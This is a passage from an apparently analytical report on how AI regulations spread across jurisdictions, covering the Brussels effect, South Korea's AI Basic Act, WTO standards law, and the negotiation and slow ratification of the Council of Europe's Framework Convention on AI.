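| CFC aerosols (Oregon, 1975; United States, 1978) | Montreal Protocol, 1987 | 12 | Yes | Yes in the United States; Europe disagreed | Yes, few producers | Yes |
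| Airline emissions (EU, 2008) | Weaker ICAO scheme, 2016 | 8 | The EU did; the United States resisted | No | Yes | Yes |

None of the four conditions held in every case. A forum existed in five of the six, but having one was not enough. The United States failed to get a bribery agreement at the UN and in the trade talks before it succeeded at the OECD, and the EU's airline charge became weaker at ICAO.

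Low cost to companies seems to matter more than visible compliance. The rules on bribery and airline emissions were the ones that foreign governments most clearly expected to be expensive for their companies. The bribery rule took the longest to become a treaty, and the airline emissions rule lost much of its strength. Visible compliance also helps, but the bribery convention shows that governments can do without it. Because bribes are secret, the convention relies on company accounts and on help between prosecutors.

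The role of a leading power depends on what the rule does. The seabed and Arctic rules gave countries new rights, and spread without anyone needing to restrain a competitor. The rules on bribery, CFCs and airline emissions imposed costly duties on companies, and in each case a major power pushed for international rules. The United States supported the efforts on bribery and CFCs, which ended in binding treaties, and fought the one on airline emissions, which ended in a weaker scheme. Three cases are too few to establish a pattern, but they are discouraging for any AI treaty that Washington opposes.

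These examples also make success look more common than it is. People remember domestic rules that became treaties, but rules that no other country adopted leave historians little to find. Even the successes involved many failures, such as the UN talks on bribery and Canada's defeats in 1972 and 1973. If the OECD talks had failed as well, the American bribery law might now look like an odd national experiment. The table therefore can't show how likely a domestic rule is to become international law. It probably also understates how long the process takes, because it leaves out rules that are still waiting. A fair estimate would have to start with a list of domestic rules and follow all of them, including those that never spread.

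### Which conditions hold for AI?

The Council of Europe has already produced a treaty on AI, so a forum exists. Some of the rules would also be cheap to adopt. Large developers already publish safety frameworks, and most countries have no frontier developer to burden, just as most had no icy waters when they accepted Article 234. But the costs fall mainly on the United States and China, whose consent matters most, and the EU's rules for high-risk AI systems would be expensive to copy.

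Compliance is hard to verify because outsiders can check whether a company has published a framework but cannot easily see how it tests a model or secures the weights. Rules modeled on the bribery convention could partly address this by requiring companies to keep reliable internal records and governments to help each other investigate.

The most important missing condition is a leading AI power that wants its competitors bound by the same rules. The EU wants its rules to cover foreign developers, but most of the leading developers are American, and President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws to target them. For now, AI therefore resembles the airline dispute more than the bribery case. This could change if Congress enacted a national version of SB 53 and American developers then demanded that Chinese and European rivals face the same duties.

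The three treaties that grew out of regulatory statutes took 12 to 20 years from the first domestic law to the agreed text. At that pace, a treaty based on SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025, would be agreed between 2037 and 2045. The example of ships' lights shows that governments can act within two years when a rule costs little and every country is safer if the others follow it too.

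## How do AI rules spread from one jurisdiction to another?

The bribery and ozone treaties came about because governments persuaded each other to accept rules that one of them already had. Rules also spread without negotiation, when companies apply them worldwide or foreign legislatures copy them. Neither process creates an international obligation, but both affect how many companies and countries already follow a rule when treaty talks begin. Technical standards can have slightly more legal force, because a trade treaty requires governments to base some of their regulations on them.

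### From the California effect to the Brussels effect

The political scientist David Vogel described the California effect in his 1995 book *Trading Up*. California set stricter limits on car exhaust than the rest of the United States, and federal law let other states adopt them. Carmakers that wanted Californian customers had to build cleaner cars. Once they had paid for the technology, they had less reason to resist strict limits elsewhere, and some reason to want their competitors to face them too. Some evidence suggests that this also happens between countries. *The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence* (Siegmann and Anderljung, 2022) cites a study that found stricter car emission standards in countries with more multinational companies and more imports.

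The law professor Anu Bradford applied the idea to Europe. Bradford (2012), in *The Brussels Effect*, argued that the EU can spread its rules without using international institutions or seeking other countries' cooperation. An interview, Bradford (2021), in *The European Union in a globalised world*, sets out five conditions for this:

- The jurisdiction has a consumer market so large that companies cannot afford to leave it.
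- It has institutions with the expertise and power to make rules and enforce them.
- Its politicians want strict rules.
- It regulates something that cannot move away. Consumers stay where they are, whereas investors can take their money elsewhere.
- Companies find it better to follow one standard everywhere than to vary their products or conduct by market. Bradford calls this non-divisibility.

Companies may keep a single standard across markets for legal, technical or economic reasons (non-divisibility). For example, two global companies cannot merge in America while staying separate in Europe, so the strictest competition authority can stop the whole deal. Bradford thinks Vogel's theory recognises market size and economies of scale but neglects regulatory capacity, whether what is regulated can move elsewhere, and the other reasons for keeping a single standard.

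For AI, the EU meets the first four conditions fairly well, and most of the disagreement is about the fifth. California also has a large market, and many AI developers are based there. Wharton's *SB 53* counts 32 of the world's top 50 AI companies in the state and suggests that the law could become a benchmark across the country and perhaps abroad, as California's car and privacy rules did. It also warns that companies might leave the state. In Bradford's terms, companies can move their offices but not their customers, so California can probably regulate sales to Californians more effectively than research done in San Francisco.

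Bradford separates the de facto Brussels effect, in which companies change what they do, from the de jure effect, in which governments change their laws. Companies that already comply with EU rules may lobby at home for a law that binds their local rivals. Siegmann and Anderljung found that this kind of lobbying had often spread American and Californian rules, but found only one EU example, an environmental management scheme.

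On this theory, the Brussels effect is partly a substitute for treaties. Bradford expects the EU to seek agreements mainly where market forces do not spread its rules to the countries its companies export to, or where it has little capacity to regulate. If AI developers applied European rules worldwide, the EU would have less reason to negotiate treaties making those rules binding.

### One developer in three markets

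Suppose a developer with annual revenue above $500 million trains a model with 2 × 10^26 operations and sells it in the EU, California and South Korea. The EU requires it to assess and limit severe risks, and California requires it to publish a safety framework and follow it. South Korea has safety duties for systems trained with at least 10^26 total operations. According to Cooley's *South Korea's AI Basic Act* (2026), their operators may have to carry out a risk management plan, protect users throughout the system's life and report what they have done.

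The developer trains the model once, at great expense. It can test once whether the model helps people make biological weapons and use the result in the EU, California and South Korea. Its protections against theft of the model's weights also apply everywhere. Training a second version with fewer safeguards for countries with weaker rules would cost far more than giving everyone the same model. It therefore makes sense for the developer to run one safety process that meets the strictest requirement on each point, and to file separate paperwork in each jurisdiction.

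The finished product is much easier to vary by jurisdiction. The developer can switch off emotion recognition for European employers, label generated videos only where the law requires it, or decline to launch in a country. Siegmann and Anderljung attribute the difference to how early the versions must diverge. It is expensive to change something fundamental early in development and then maintain two systems, but cheap to add a notice at the end.

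Withholding a product can also undermine the single safety process. The developer could release the model in California as soon as it had met SB 53, then spend six months finishing the extra European work before releasing it in the EU. Europeans would eventually get the same model, but Californians would have used it for those six months without the benefit of the EU's rules.

Companies have responded to EU rules both by applying them worldwide and by withholding products from the EU. In May 2018 Microsoft announced that it would extend the main rights in the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), such as the right to see and delete one's data, to its customers worldwide. In July 2024 Meta said that European regulation was too unpredictable for it to release its coming multimodal models, which handle images as well as text, in the EU. That September it released Llama 3.2 under a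 licence that withheld the multimodal versions from people and companies based there. Meta's main complaint was about data-protection law, the same body of rules that had led Microsoft to raise its standards worldwide.

The leading AI developers generally put each model through one safety process, whatever the market. But many had published safety frameworks before the EU's duties or SB 53 applied, so it is hard to tell how much of that process is due to European law.

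Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues (2026), in *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions*, report two opposing views on whether AI rules are divisible. On one view, a provider can sell the same model everywhere but give full documentation only to European customers and the minimum to others. Running two tiers costs little because the model, the expensive part, is already built. On the other view, the safety measures in the EU's Code of Practice all apply to the model itself, so the Code becomes a worldwide baseline for the companies that signed it. The disagreement is narrower for frontier models, which the first view treats as an exception if the EU demands changes to the model early enough. Rules about testing, security and training should therefore spread to other jurisdictions with the model, while rules about documents, labels and particular uses probably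 will not.

### Why data-protection law travelled further

European politicians hoped the AI Act would spread as the GDPR had. The GDPR gives people a right not to be subject to decisions made solely by automated processing, and *Bridging the Global Divide in AI Regulation* (Park, 2023) found versions of this right in many other jurisdictions, including US states. China's 2021 privacy law gives citizens similar protections against companies, though not against the government. ITIF's *How the Brussels Effect Hinders Innovation in the Global South* (2026), which opposes the trend, cites a study that found strong signs of "Europeanisation" in privacy rules outside Europe.

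Privacy law had two advantages that the AI Act lacks. Companies had to rebuild the systems that store and process data, and after that they saved little by keeping a weaker version for other markets. Governments also benefited directly from copying the law, because if the European Commission finds a country's privacy protection adequate, companies can send personal data there from the EU without special safeguards. The AI Act offers no such status, so a Brazilian AI law modelled on it would not give Brazilian companies easier access to the European market. Siegmann and Anderljung had already thought the EU was unlikely to spread its AI rules by making market access depend on equivalent foreign laws.

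According to *The Global Majority in International AI Governance* (2026), critics argue that EU-style rules can fit badly in poorer countries with different social norms, economies and capacity to enforce them. A government that copies a law it cannot enforce also adds little to the state practice a lawyer could later cite.

### The 2022 forecast

When the AI Act was still a proposal, Siegmann and Anderljung predicted that companies would probably apply some of its high-risk rules outside Europe, especially for medical devices, software that manages workers, some legal technology and some biometric systems. Multinational companies sell these products in many countries, and the rules would affect how they build them. Siegmann and Anderljung expected less spread from the rules on credit scoring, which companies tend to adapt to each country, and from the Act's bans, since a company can obey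 a ban by removing the product from Europe. They thought disclosure rules for chatbots might spread a little if customers came to see the labels as honest, and that foundation models, which other products build on, might also carry European rules abroad.

They also thought it likely that other governments would copy parts of the law, and described four ways this could happen:

- A government may adopt the European text because it expects it to work, or because it has seen it work.
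- The EU may promote its approach in negotiations and international bodies.
- Companies that already comply may lobby for the same rules at home.
- The EU may use trade conditions or other economic pressure.

*The Brussels Effect and Artificial Intelligence*, a 2022 report, predicted that the EU's AI rules would mostly be copied by countries that are smaller than the United States and China, trade heavily with the EU, and have no large AI companies of their own to object. According to the report, the US federal government was much less likely to copy the rules, though California might adopt some European ideas. Brookings' *The EU AI Act will have global impact, but a limited Brussels Effect*, published the same year, predicted that the rules would spread less.

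### The record so far

The table covers the main jurisdictions outside the EU and the United States. Its July 2026 statuses come from the survey by Schwab and colleagues, which covers texts published by 30 July.

| Jurisdiction | What it shares with an earlier model | Likely model | Status |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korea | Stricter duties for high-impact AI; safety duties from 10^26 operations | EU and Colorado for the structure; threshold equals the American figure | In force since 22 January 2026, with fines suspended at first |
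| Vietnam | Sorts AI systems by risk | Resembles the EU | Passed December 2025; in force since March 2026 |
| Peru | Risk-based AI rules | EU | In force, with weak oversight |
| Brazil | Risk-based bill with duties on providers | EU | Passed by the Senate in December 2024; still a bill in July 2026 |
| Canada | Duties for high-impact systems | EU | Lapsed in January 2025 |
| Chile | Risk-based bill | Resembles the EU | Still a bill in July 2026 |
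| Kenya and Nigeria | Bills that would make providers assess risks | Unclear | Still bills in July 2026 |
| Japan | Guidance on advanced AI | International principles agreed by the G7 | Promotion law of 2025 has no fines; no binding rules aimed at general-purpose models |
| United Kingdom | Existing regulators handle AI in their own fields | Its own | No general AI law |

South Korea is the best evidence that jurisdictions copy each other's AI rules. In *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, Eichen describes the law as following the EU AI Act and a Colorado law on high-risk AI. But the Korean government kept the burden light. IAPP's *South Korea's AI Act designed to be all roar, no bite* explains that the science ministry could have used its enforcement decree to add to the list of high-risk systems but chose not to. In *South Korea sticks with draft AI-law decree, pledges flexible management*,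 Yoo (2025) reported that the ministry refused to suspend the law's duties but promised flexible enforcement and a temporary halt to fines.

The compute threshold came in with the same decree. It equals the American figure, which is ten times the EU's. Korean officials may have taken the number from the United States, or they may have picked a high one so that few companies would qualify, which is how IAPP reads the decree as a whole. (Some English accounts, including the Stimson Center's *South Korea's AI Basic Act*, give the figure as operations per second. That is a measure of a computer's speed, whereas the threshold counts the total used in training.)

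Whatever its origin, the Korean figure would strengthen the case for 10^26 if treaty negotiators wanted a number that several governments already use.

Korean officials called the inclusion of safety duties for frontier AI a world-first legislative step, according to *South Korea sets AI safety rules, first in world* (Jie, 2026). South Korea was the first individual country to impose such duties, but the EU's had already applied since August 2025 and California's for three weeks. The Korean law is also narrower than both, because neither the Act nor its decree creates a channel for reporting serious incidents. Schwab and colleagues found that the only duty to report such incidents in South Korea was in voluntary guidelines for financial companies. The government was consulting on a further notice for high-performance AI, which might partly fill this gap.

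South Korea's AI Basic Act affects foreign companies. In *South Korea AI Basic Act*, the US International Trade Administration advises American companies to assess whether they comply before they launch AI products there.

Elsewhere the copying is mostly unfinished. Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act died when Parliament's session ended in January 2025, after more than two years of debate. Brazil's main AI bill had been before its legislature for over three years by July 2026, although a binding resolution already required Brazilian courts to report some generative AI failures within 72 hours. CEPA's *Burying the Brussels Effect* called Peru the main follower of the European model, with two AI laws and seventeen bills, but reported that analysts doubted anyone would enforce them. Vietnam's law is in force and has risk tiers like the EU's, though the similarity does not prove that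 the EU was the source.

Schwab and colleagues studied twenty jurisdictions, including the EU but not the United States or China, and found that their AI rules cover similar subjects but are mostly voluntary. Sixteen had provisions in at least three of four areas: assessing severe risks, testing, prohibitions and incident reporting. Only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Only the EU and South Korea used a computation threshold or similar test of capability to decide which models to regulate, and no jurisdiction outside the EU required developers to evaluate their models. The survey based its categories partly on the EU's AI Act, which makes the EU look more complete than a neutral measure might, but this bias cannot explain why the other governments' rules were mostly voluntary.

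Siegmann and Anderljung's most confident prediction, that companies would apply the high-risk rules abroad, has not yet been tested. Those rules do not start until December 2027, so companies have not been legally required to comply with them even in Europe. South Korea fits their forecast about copying by governments, as do the bills in Brazil and Canada, at least as attempts, and the absence of a federal copy in the United States. But the more modest Brookings forecast looks more accurate so far. The AI Act became law only in August 2024, and a slow legislature might still copy it, so the record supports a judgment about little beyond the first two years.

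### Why governments have chosen lighter models

Some of the resistance comes from the design of the AI Act. Its high-risk rules borrow from European product-safety law, in which a manufacturer checks a product against technical requirements before selling it. This works well for a lift, because engineers can test the brakes. A recruitment tool is harder to check, because it may pass every laboratory test and still treat applicants unfairly when an employer uses it on a different group of people. The harm depends on the user as well as the product, and some of the people harmed never learn of it.

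Park objects that the Act applies the same duties to systems that pose very different problems. A self-driving system mainly needs to be safe, while a system that allocates loans mainly needs to be fair and able to explain its decisions. Park would set rules by the task an AI performs and would not define general-purpose models as a legal category. This is close to the approach of the United Kingdom, Israel and Switzerland. However, it is weaker against severe risks, because a model's ability to help with a biological weapon is largely determined in training, and a regulator that looks only at lending or hiring would have no reason to test for it.

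Lee-Makiyama and Lozano argue in *Empires of Exceptionalism* that the EU's AI Act would fit badly anywhere else. The EU wrote it partly because of Europe's history of authoritarian government and partly to stop 27 national laws from dividing its market, a problem most other countries do not have. They also present SB 1047 as a failed attempt to borrow from the Act, but this argument is weaker because the bill took its compute threshold from a US executive order and covered only disasters.

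The EU's delays have made copying its AI rules harder to justify. The high-risk rules have been postponed, so a cautious government that might wait to see whether they work will have no results to study before 2028. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* argues that a law must be good before it can serve as a model, particularly in a field that changes this quickly. The Takshashila Institution's *Is Geopolitics Reversing the Brussels Effect* (2025) also blames politics, pointing to lobbying by industry and EU member states against the Act's rollout, and to American and Chinese plans that treat AI as a race.

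*Brussels effect or experimentalism* (Crum, 2025) concludes that the EU AI Act's influence abroad looks more like experimentalist governance than the Brussels effect. Under experimentalist governance, jurisdictions pursue similar broad aims in their own ways, compare results and revise their rules. South Korea fits this description well because it adopted a European structure but set a different threshold and delayed the fines. In international law, such borrowing is more likely to produce agreement on general aims than on specific duties.

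### From a technical standard to a trade obligation

A technical standard is a detailed document on how to make, test or manage something. ISO writes international standards through its national member bodies, and European countries have many votes. Siegmann and Anderljung note that European product-safety standards have often influenced ISO's work, although the United States and China have become more active on AI.

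An EU rule could become an international standard through standards bodies. The AI Act sets a broad requirement, such as managing risks, and the European Commission asks the European standards bodies, CEN and CENELEC, to work out the details. Under Article 40, a company that follows the resulting harmonised standard is presumed to meet the requirements the standard covers. A 1991 agreement between CEN and ISO lets one of them lead on a draft while both vote on it, so a European text can become an ISO standard, or Europe can adopt an ISO text.

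ISO and its electrical counterpart, the IEC, already have a standard for how organisations should manage AI, ISO/IEC 42001. But *Bridging AI Risk Frameworks* (2026) explains that a certificate under it does not show compliance with the EU's AI Act, because only harmonised European standards carry a presumption of compliance. Those standards are late, and Schwab and colleagues found that none yet existed for general-purpose models.

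If a suitable international standard did exist, trade law would give it more force. The World Trade Organization (WTO) Agreement on Technical Barriers to Trade covers technical regulations, which are mandatory rules on a product's characteristics or how it is made. Under Article 2.4, members must base these regulations on relevant international standards, or the relevant parts of them, if the standards exist or are nearly complete. Members may depart from a standard that would be ineffective or inappropriate for a legitimate objective, such as safety or national security. Article 2.5 adds an incentive, because a regulation that pursues such an objective and follows the international standard is presumed not to be an unnecessary obstacle to trade.

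Suppose ISO adopted a European method for testing AI in medical scanners, and Brazil then decided to regulate those scanners. Brazil would have to start from the ISO method or be ready to justify departing from it. Brazil accepted this duty by treaty when it joined the WTO, so the European method would gain some force there without a new treaty. The duty would also apply to California's technical regulations, because the WTO treaty makes the US federal government responsible for those made by states.

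Article 2.4 does not oblige a country to regulate, however. If Brazil had no rules on AI in scanners, it could ignore the ISO method without breaching the agreement. The agreement also covers only products, not services. Software inside a scanner is part of a product, but a company that lets customers use a frontier model over the internet looks more like a service provider. The WTO's separate agreement on services has no equally firm duty to use international standards, so the models that SB 53 and the EU's systemic-risk rules cover may fall largely outside such a duty. It is also doubtful whether Article 2.4 applies to a standard such as ISO/IEC 42001, which describes how an organisation manages AI and may contain too little about any product.

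WTO rulings add two more conditions. In a 2012 dispute over tuna labels, the Appellate Body held that a standard-setting body must be open to all WTO members for its standards to count as international. ISO should have little trouble meeting this condition, but a group limited to the EU and like-minded countries would. The second condition, from a 2002 ruling, is that the international standard must be able to meet the aims of the country whose rule is challenged. The EU had allowed only one species of fish to be sold as sardines, while an international food standard let other species use the name with a qualification. Peru, which exported one of those other species, won by showing that the standard would have met the EU's aims.

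The sardine case shows a risk of trying to spread strict AI rules through ISO. If the members settled on a weak standard for some AI product, another country could use it to challenge a stricter European regulation, even though the EU had helped to write the standard. The challenger would have to prove that the weak standard was good enough for the EU's purposes, which might be difficult where lives were at stake.

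## How far did EU rules shape the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and why is it not in force?

Trade law gives a European standard some force abroad only where another country chooses to regulate the same product. A treaty can require more, because a country that ratifies it must act even if it had no AI rules before. The EU helped write the Council of Europe's Framework Convention while finishing the AI Act, and obtained a text that EU law already satisfied. But the treaty contains little of the Act's detail, and no country has yet ratified it.

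### How governments negotiated the treaty

In December 2020 a Council of Europe committee published a study in favor of a framework convention, a treaty that sets broad principles and leaves the details to each country. The study argued that detailed duties would be premature, that more countries would join a looser text, and that rigid rules might obstruct innovation. A new Committee on Artificial Intelligence took over in January 2022 to draft the treaty.

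Only the Council of Europe's 46 members could vote in the treaty talks, which included 11 other countries. Seven of the 11 were from the Americas (the United States, Canada, Mexico, Costa Rica, Peru, Uruguay and Argentina), and the rest were Japan, Australia, Israel and the Holy See, according to *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights* (2024). China, India and Russia were absent. Hoxtell interviewed seven people, most of them participants, and concluded that the European Commission and the United States dominated the talks (*Global AI Regulation at a Time of Transformation*, 2025). Campaign groups, academics and companies sent 68 representatives, who could speak in the full sessions, but governments kept them out of the drafting group.

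EU legislators were still considering the AI Act in 2022, and the Commission did not want a treaty that might contradict it. Commission officials deliberately slowed the talks until EU governments gave them a mandate in November 2022, so serious negotiation began only in spring 2023. The EU then sought a treaty it could comply with by following the AI Act. Negotiators finished the text in March 2024, the Council of Europe adopted it on 17 May, and it opened for signature on 5 September.

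The EU could accept a vague treaty because it would not weaken the AI Act inside Europe. The Commission and several EU governments, including those of Germany, France and Spain, wanted many countries to sign, even if that made the treaty less ambitious. The United States wanted flexibility too, because Congress had not decided how to regulate AI and President Biden's officials did not want to promise more abroad than existing American law allowed.

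### What the treaty shares with the AI Act

When the treaty opened for signature, Commission President Ursula von der Leyen wrote that the AI Act "goes global", as Eunews reported. Hoxtell makes a milder claim, that the Commission brought several ideas from the Act into the treaty, including duties in proportion to risk, telling people when they are dealing with AI, and "sandboxes" in which companies can test systems under supervision. But the main evidence is an interview with a Commission representative, who may have overstated the Commission's success. Some of the ideas are also older than the Act, which the Commission proposed in April 2021. The 2020 study had already called for human oversight, transparency and record-keeping.

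| Subject | EU AI Act | Framework Convention |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of AI | A machine-based system that infers from its input how to produce outputs such as predictions, content or decisions | Nearly the same words |
| Risk | Bans some uses and sets detailed duties for listed high-risk uses | Countries must have measures to identify, assess, prevent and mitigate risks, and must assess whether any use needs a ban or moratorium |
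| Transparency | Companies must disclose that a chatbot is automated and label deepfakes | Countries must "seek to ensure" such notice where appropriate, and have measures for identifying AI-generated content |
| Remedies | People can complain to a national authority, and can ask for an explanation of some decisions made with high-risk systems | People must be able to complain, and to get enough information to contest decisions by systems that could significantly affect human rights |

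The shared definition is weak evidence of EU influence, because both texts follow one that the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) revised in November 2023. Companies at the talks had also asked for the OECD's definition.

The EU's influence on the treaty's approach to risk is harder to judge. The Loop's *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* argues that this approach mirrors the AI Act's and shows the EU's significant influence. But the first draft, from June 2022, was much closer to the Act than the final text is. It had separate levels for significant and unacceptable risk, and would have banned some systems outright. Negotiators removed these levels early on, for reasons that are unknown because the talks were confidential. A July 2023 draft also removed specific individual rights, such as the right to human review of a decision. The treaty kept the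 principle that greater risks call for stricter measures, but not the categories that give this principle a definite meaning in EU law.

One advantage of the treaty's looser wording is that it can cover systems the AI Act exempts from its high-risk duties. For example, the AI Act could exempt a system that an asylum office uses only to sort incoming files, because the task is narrow and procedural. The treaty has no such exemption, and its general duties cover any system that could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law.

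The treaty has no compute threshold, no separate duties for general-purpose models, and no deadline for reporting incidents. It therefore leaves out almost everything EU law shares with the laws of California and New York. A country could ratify it without requiring frontier developers to write a safety framework or protect their models' weights.

### The choice over private companies

Negotiators argued most about whether the treaty should cover companies. The Commission wanted it to cover them by default, unless a country opted out. The United States would accept binding rules only for public bodies and the private contractors acting for them, and wanted other companies left out unless a country opted in. American officials could already set terms for federal agencies and their contractors, but had little power over how other companies used AI. Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom backed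 the American position.

Hoxtell describes the result as a victory for the opt-in and sometimes writes as if the treaty excluded the private sector altogether, but Article 3 requires every party to address the risks that private companies' use of AI poses to human rights, democracy and the rule of law. A party can do so by applying the treaty's principles and duties to companies or by taking "other appropriate measures", and it must declare which it has chosen, a requirement the Commission secured. The treaty's official Explanatory Report accepts voluntary measures, so a party that chooses the second option can require very little of companies.

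Norway has chosen to apply the treaty's principles and duties to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen to take other appropriate measures, according to the Dutch government's treaty register (Overheid.nl, *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). If both countries ratify, the difference could matter when a bank uses AI that turns down loan applicants because of their ethnic background. Norway would have to make sure that the applicants could get enough information to contest the decision. Ukraine might argue that a voluntary code for banks satisfied the treaty, although its other human rights obligations would still apply. If a tax office used similar software, both countries would have to meet all of the treaty's duties.

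Campaign groups argued that most of AI's risks come from how private companies design and use it. One of them, AlgorithmWatch, said that leaving companies out of the treaty "would send a dangerous signal". Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reported that Nick Reiners, an analyst at the consultancy Eurasia Group, thought the opt-in made the treaty not especially binding. Thomas Schneider, who chaired the negotiating committee, defended the treaty as "binding yet flexible", saying governments needed room to fit its duties into their own legal systems.

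American negotiators had insisted that they could sign only if the treaty did not cover companies by default. The EU gave up default coverage partly to attract the United States, which did sign, but Hoxtell considers it highly unlikely that the country will ratify under President Trump. The concession may still prove worthwhile if Canada, Japan and the United Kingdom ratify, since they wanted the same flexibility.

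### The exclusion of national security

The United States wanted the treaty to cover more of national security than the EU did. The Commission's 2021 proposal for the AI Act had exempted military uses but not national security in general. EU governments insisted on a wider exemption, because the EU's founding treaties leave national security to each member country. Once the wider exemption was in the AI Act, it also settled the EU's position in the treaty talks, and the Commission received no mandate to include national security.

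American officials thought a treaty covering national security would force governments with poor human rights records, such as China's, to either accept limits on surveillance and similar uses or stay out. They also worried that an exemption would set a bad example if the treaty became a global standard. They eventually gave way, and Article 3 excludes activities that protect national security interests, on the understanding that countries carry them out consistently with international law, including human rights law, and with respect for democratic institutions.

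This is the best-documented case of the AI Act shaping the treaty, because the EU held to the position in its own legislation and prevailed over American opposition. However, the provision the treaty took from the Act is an exemption.

Campaigners warned that governments could use the exclusion as cover for violating people's rights. Reiners cited Israel's use of AI to select and attack targets in Gaza as an example of what the treaty would not affect. Existing human rights law still applies to intelligence agencies and armed forces, but people affected by their use of AI would not have the treaty's safeguards, such as records that help them challenge a decision made with AI.

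### Why the treaty is not in force

The treaty needs five ratifications, at least three of them from members of the Council of Europe. According to LexBlog, three months must pass after the fifth ratification, and the treaty then takes effect on the first day of the following month. If the fifth ratification arrived on 15 January 2027, for example, the treaty would take effect on 1 May.

The EU ratified the treaty on 15 May 2026 at a ministerial meeting in Chișinău, Moldova (Council of Europe, 2026). The Dutch register listed no other ratification as of 23 October. By then 20 countries had signed, most recently Albania in June. Fifteen are members of the Council of Europe, and the other five are Canada, Israel, Japan, the United States and Uruguay.

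None of the EU's 27 member countries is on the list, although all belong to the Council of Europe. EU governments approved the treaty in *Council Decision (EU) 2026/1080* (2026), which explains why their countries are absent. The decision came from the Council of the European Union, an EU institution separate from the Council of Europe. Under EU law, only the EU may conclude an agreement that could affect its common rules. The decision found that the treaty and the AI Act "coincide to a large extent" and concluded that only the EU should become a party.

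The similarity to the AI Act therefore made the treaty easy for the EU to ratify but harder to bring into force. The EU's ratification counts as one of the five required, but not as one of the three that must come from Council of Europe members, because the EU is not a member. Those three must come from the 19 members outside the EU, and the remaining one from another of those members or another eligible country. If France, Germany and Italy could ratify for themselves, the treaty might need only one more party.

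Of the fifteen Council of Europe members that have signed the treaty, ten have close ties to EU law. Albania, Bosnia and Herzegovina, Georgia, Moldova, Montenegro, North Macedonia and Ukraine are candidates to join the EU, while Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway take part in its single market. These countries could probably ratify with little extra effort, because they expect to adopt much of the AI Act anyway. Ratification by four of them would be enough to bring the treaty into force, but it would then apply mainly among countries that already follow EU rules.

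The EU declared that it would apply the treaty to private companies through the AI Act, whose high-risk rules do not start until December 2027. If the treaty took effect in May 2027, the EU would be bound by it for seven months before those rules applied, and would have to rely in the meantime on other EU laws, such as those on data protection and discrimination.

### What signing already requires

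Under Article 18 of the Vienna Convention, signatories must already avoid defeating the treaty's object and purpose, but failing to carry out the treaty does not by itself breach this duty. If a Canadian ministry used a chatbot without disclosing it, Canada would almost certainly not violate Article 18. A law barring all challenges to government decisions made with AI might violate it, because the law would remove the protection that the treaty exists to provide.

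The United States has never ratified the Vienna Convention but has long treated much of it as customary law. It could free itself from the duty by announcing that it will not join the AI treaty. The Dutch register listed no such announcement in October 2026, so the United States was still a signatory.

Mujib Jimoh, an international lawyer, calls the treaty "expressive hard law", according to Portfolio. He means that it has the form of a binding treaty but for now mainly lets governments express support for a principle. Governments that sign gain a reputation for defending human rights, but the text is too general, and the treaty's institutions too far from starting work, to force quick changes at home. Jimoh thinks signing still matters because Article 18 gives it some legal effect.

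Jimoh offers two explanations for the slow ratification. The first is that the routine steps take time, because parliaments must vote, ministries must check existing laws, and some countries must write new ones. The second is political. Once the treaty is in force, its parties will meet to interpret it and monitor how each country applies it. Governments that treat AI as industrial policy and national security may not want a body that could gradually limit their choices, particularly if their competitors don't join.

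Jimoh's political explanation is plausible, but the delay so far does not prove it. The Council of Europe's Convention on Cybercrime also needed five ratifications, including three from member states. It opened for signature in November 2001 and took effect 31 months later, in July 2004. The AI treaty would take as long if it took effect in April 2027. If the candidate countries, which have the least reason to resist, still have not ratified it a year or two after that, the political explanation will look much stronger.

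### Could the treaty create customary law?

Under the *North Sea* judgment, a treaty provision can become custom only if it could serve as a general rule, and the Framework Convention does poorly on this test. It requires governments only to "seek to ensure", where appropriate, that people know they are dealing with AI, so a government can defend almost any practice short of doing nothing. Each party may also choose other measures instead of applying the treaty's principles to private companies. A duty to apply them to companies is therefore open to the same objection as the equidistance rule in *North Sea*, which states could opt out of.

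The treaty is even further from showing that countries outside it accept its rules as law. About a tenth of the UN's members have signed it, and three quarters of those signatories belong to the Council of Europe. If the first parties are mostly countries preparing to adopt EU law, their conduct will show that they are keeping their promises to the EU and to each other. A country such as India or Brazil would provide better evidence if it gave people a remedy against decisions made by AI and said that international law required it to.

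The Explanatory Report also states that the treaty is not intended to create new human rights or human rights obligations, so a lawyer could cite it more convincingly to show that existing duties cover AI than to prove a new duty. This modest use may matter first in the European Court of Human Rights, which hears complaints against all 46 members of the Council of Europe. Hoxtell expects the treaty to help judges apply existing rights to AI. That could affect members that never ratify it, because the court sometimes considers treaties that the country in the case has not accepted, as it did in *Demir and Baykara v. Turkey* (2008). It would not affect countries outside Europe.

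### What the Conference of the Parties could add

Once the treaty takes effect, its parties will form a Conference of the Parties to exchange information, recommend how to interpret and apply the treaty, and consider amendments. The Conference will not be a court and will have no power to punish anyone. But if its members agreed on what "appropriate" notice means, for example, a government would find it harder to defend giving much weaker notice.

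The conference could build on HUDERIA, a voluntary method for assessing how an AI system affects human rights, democracy and the rule of law. The Council of Europe developed it with the Alan Turing Institute, a British research centre. About 100 participants from 30 countries attended a training session on it in June 2025. If the conference recommended HUDERIA and governments used it widely, their practice would become more uniform than the treaty's text requires, although using it would still be voluntary.

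Under a decision by the Council of the European Union, the EU will seek 27 votes in the conference, one for each of its member countries. If only four other parties had joined, with one vote each, the EU would hold 27 of the 31 votes. But the parties must adopt the voting rules by consensus within a year of the treaty taking effect, so any one of them could block the plan. The Commission should then propose that EU countries join the treaty alongside the EU. That could greatly increase the number of parties, but too late to help the treaty enter into force.

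Hoxtell suggests that the conference could attract countries, because governments may ratify early to help design it. Jimoh expects it to deter them. Both could be right about different countries. A country that dislikes the EU's plan for 27 votes has a reason to join early, when it can still block the plan, while a government that wants no outside scrutiny has a reason to wait.

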